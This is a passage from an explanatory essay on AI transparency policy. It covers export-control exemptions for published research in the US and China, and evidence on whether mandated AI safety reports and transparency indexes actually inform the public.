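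Anthropic's worry that publishing everything would help competitors is a serious objection, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. It applies most strongly to details of how to train a better model. It is a weaker reason to withhold how often a model failed a safety test, and a company that redacts both should explain each decision separately.

### Export controls and published research

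US export rules, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, can require a licence to share certain technology with certain countries. They cover technical know-how as well as goods, and explaining a controlled method to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export.

The rules generally don't apply to unclassified information that is already published, meaning the public can get it and share it without restriction, as with a paper on an open website. They also exempt "fundamental research", which is research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish and haven't agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons.

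This gives universities a reason to refuse secrecy clauses. If a company funds a university project on a controlled technology and demands the right to block any paper, the project could lose its exemption, and the professor might then need a licence to discuss the work with a doctoral student from abroad. A brief review to check for patentable inventions or the sponsor's confidential data doesn't usually cause this problem.

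China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports would also get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

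Both sets of rules encourage early publication. A Chinese laboratory that keeps a listed method private may later need a licence to share it with a partner in Singapore. If the laboratory publishes the method before the controls take effect, the exemption should cover it. Publishing afterwards is riskier, because officials might treat the publication itself as an export.

The exemptions make sense, since a government can't recall a method that anyone can download. But they reward researchers for publishing quickly, whether or not they have checked their results or considered possible misuse. They also do little to persuade a company that profits from secrecy to publish, since it would rather apply for a licence than give its method to every competitor.

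### Do required documents inform the public?

There appears to be no study of how complete the reports published under SB 53 are, or of how many people read them. The nearest evidence on completeness is the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers scored companies on what they disclosed about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the companies covered. The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved disclosure.

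Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI's published documentation described the data as a diverse mix of public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. But readers could not tell from this description whether the company had used their books or medical forum posts.

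The main readers of these documents are probably journalists, researchers and officials rather than ordinary users. Their reading can still help the public, as it did when lawmakers and reporters noticed that Gemini's report was late. A legal deadline makes such checks easier, because anyone can see whether a document has appeared by then.

Developers could easily find out whether anyone outside the industry uses their safety reports. They could put an optional question beside each report, like the one the US National Academies asked people who downloaded its reports.
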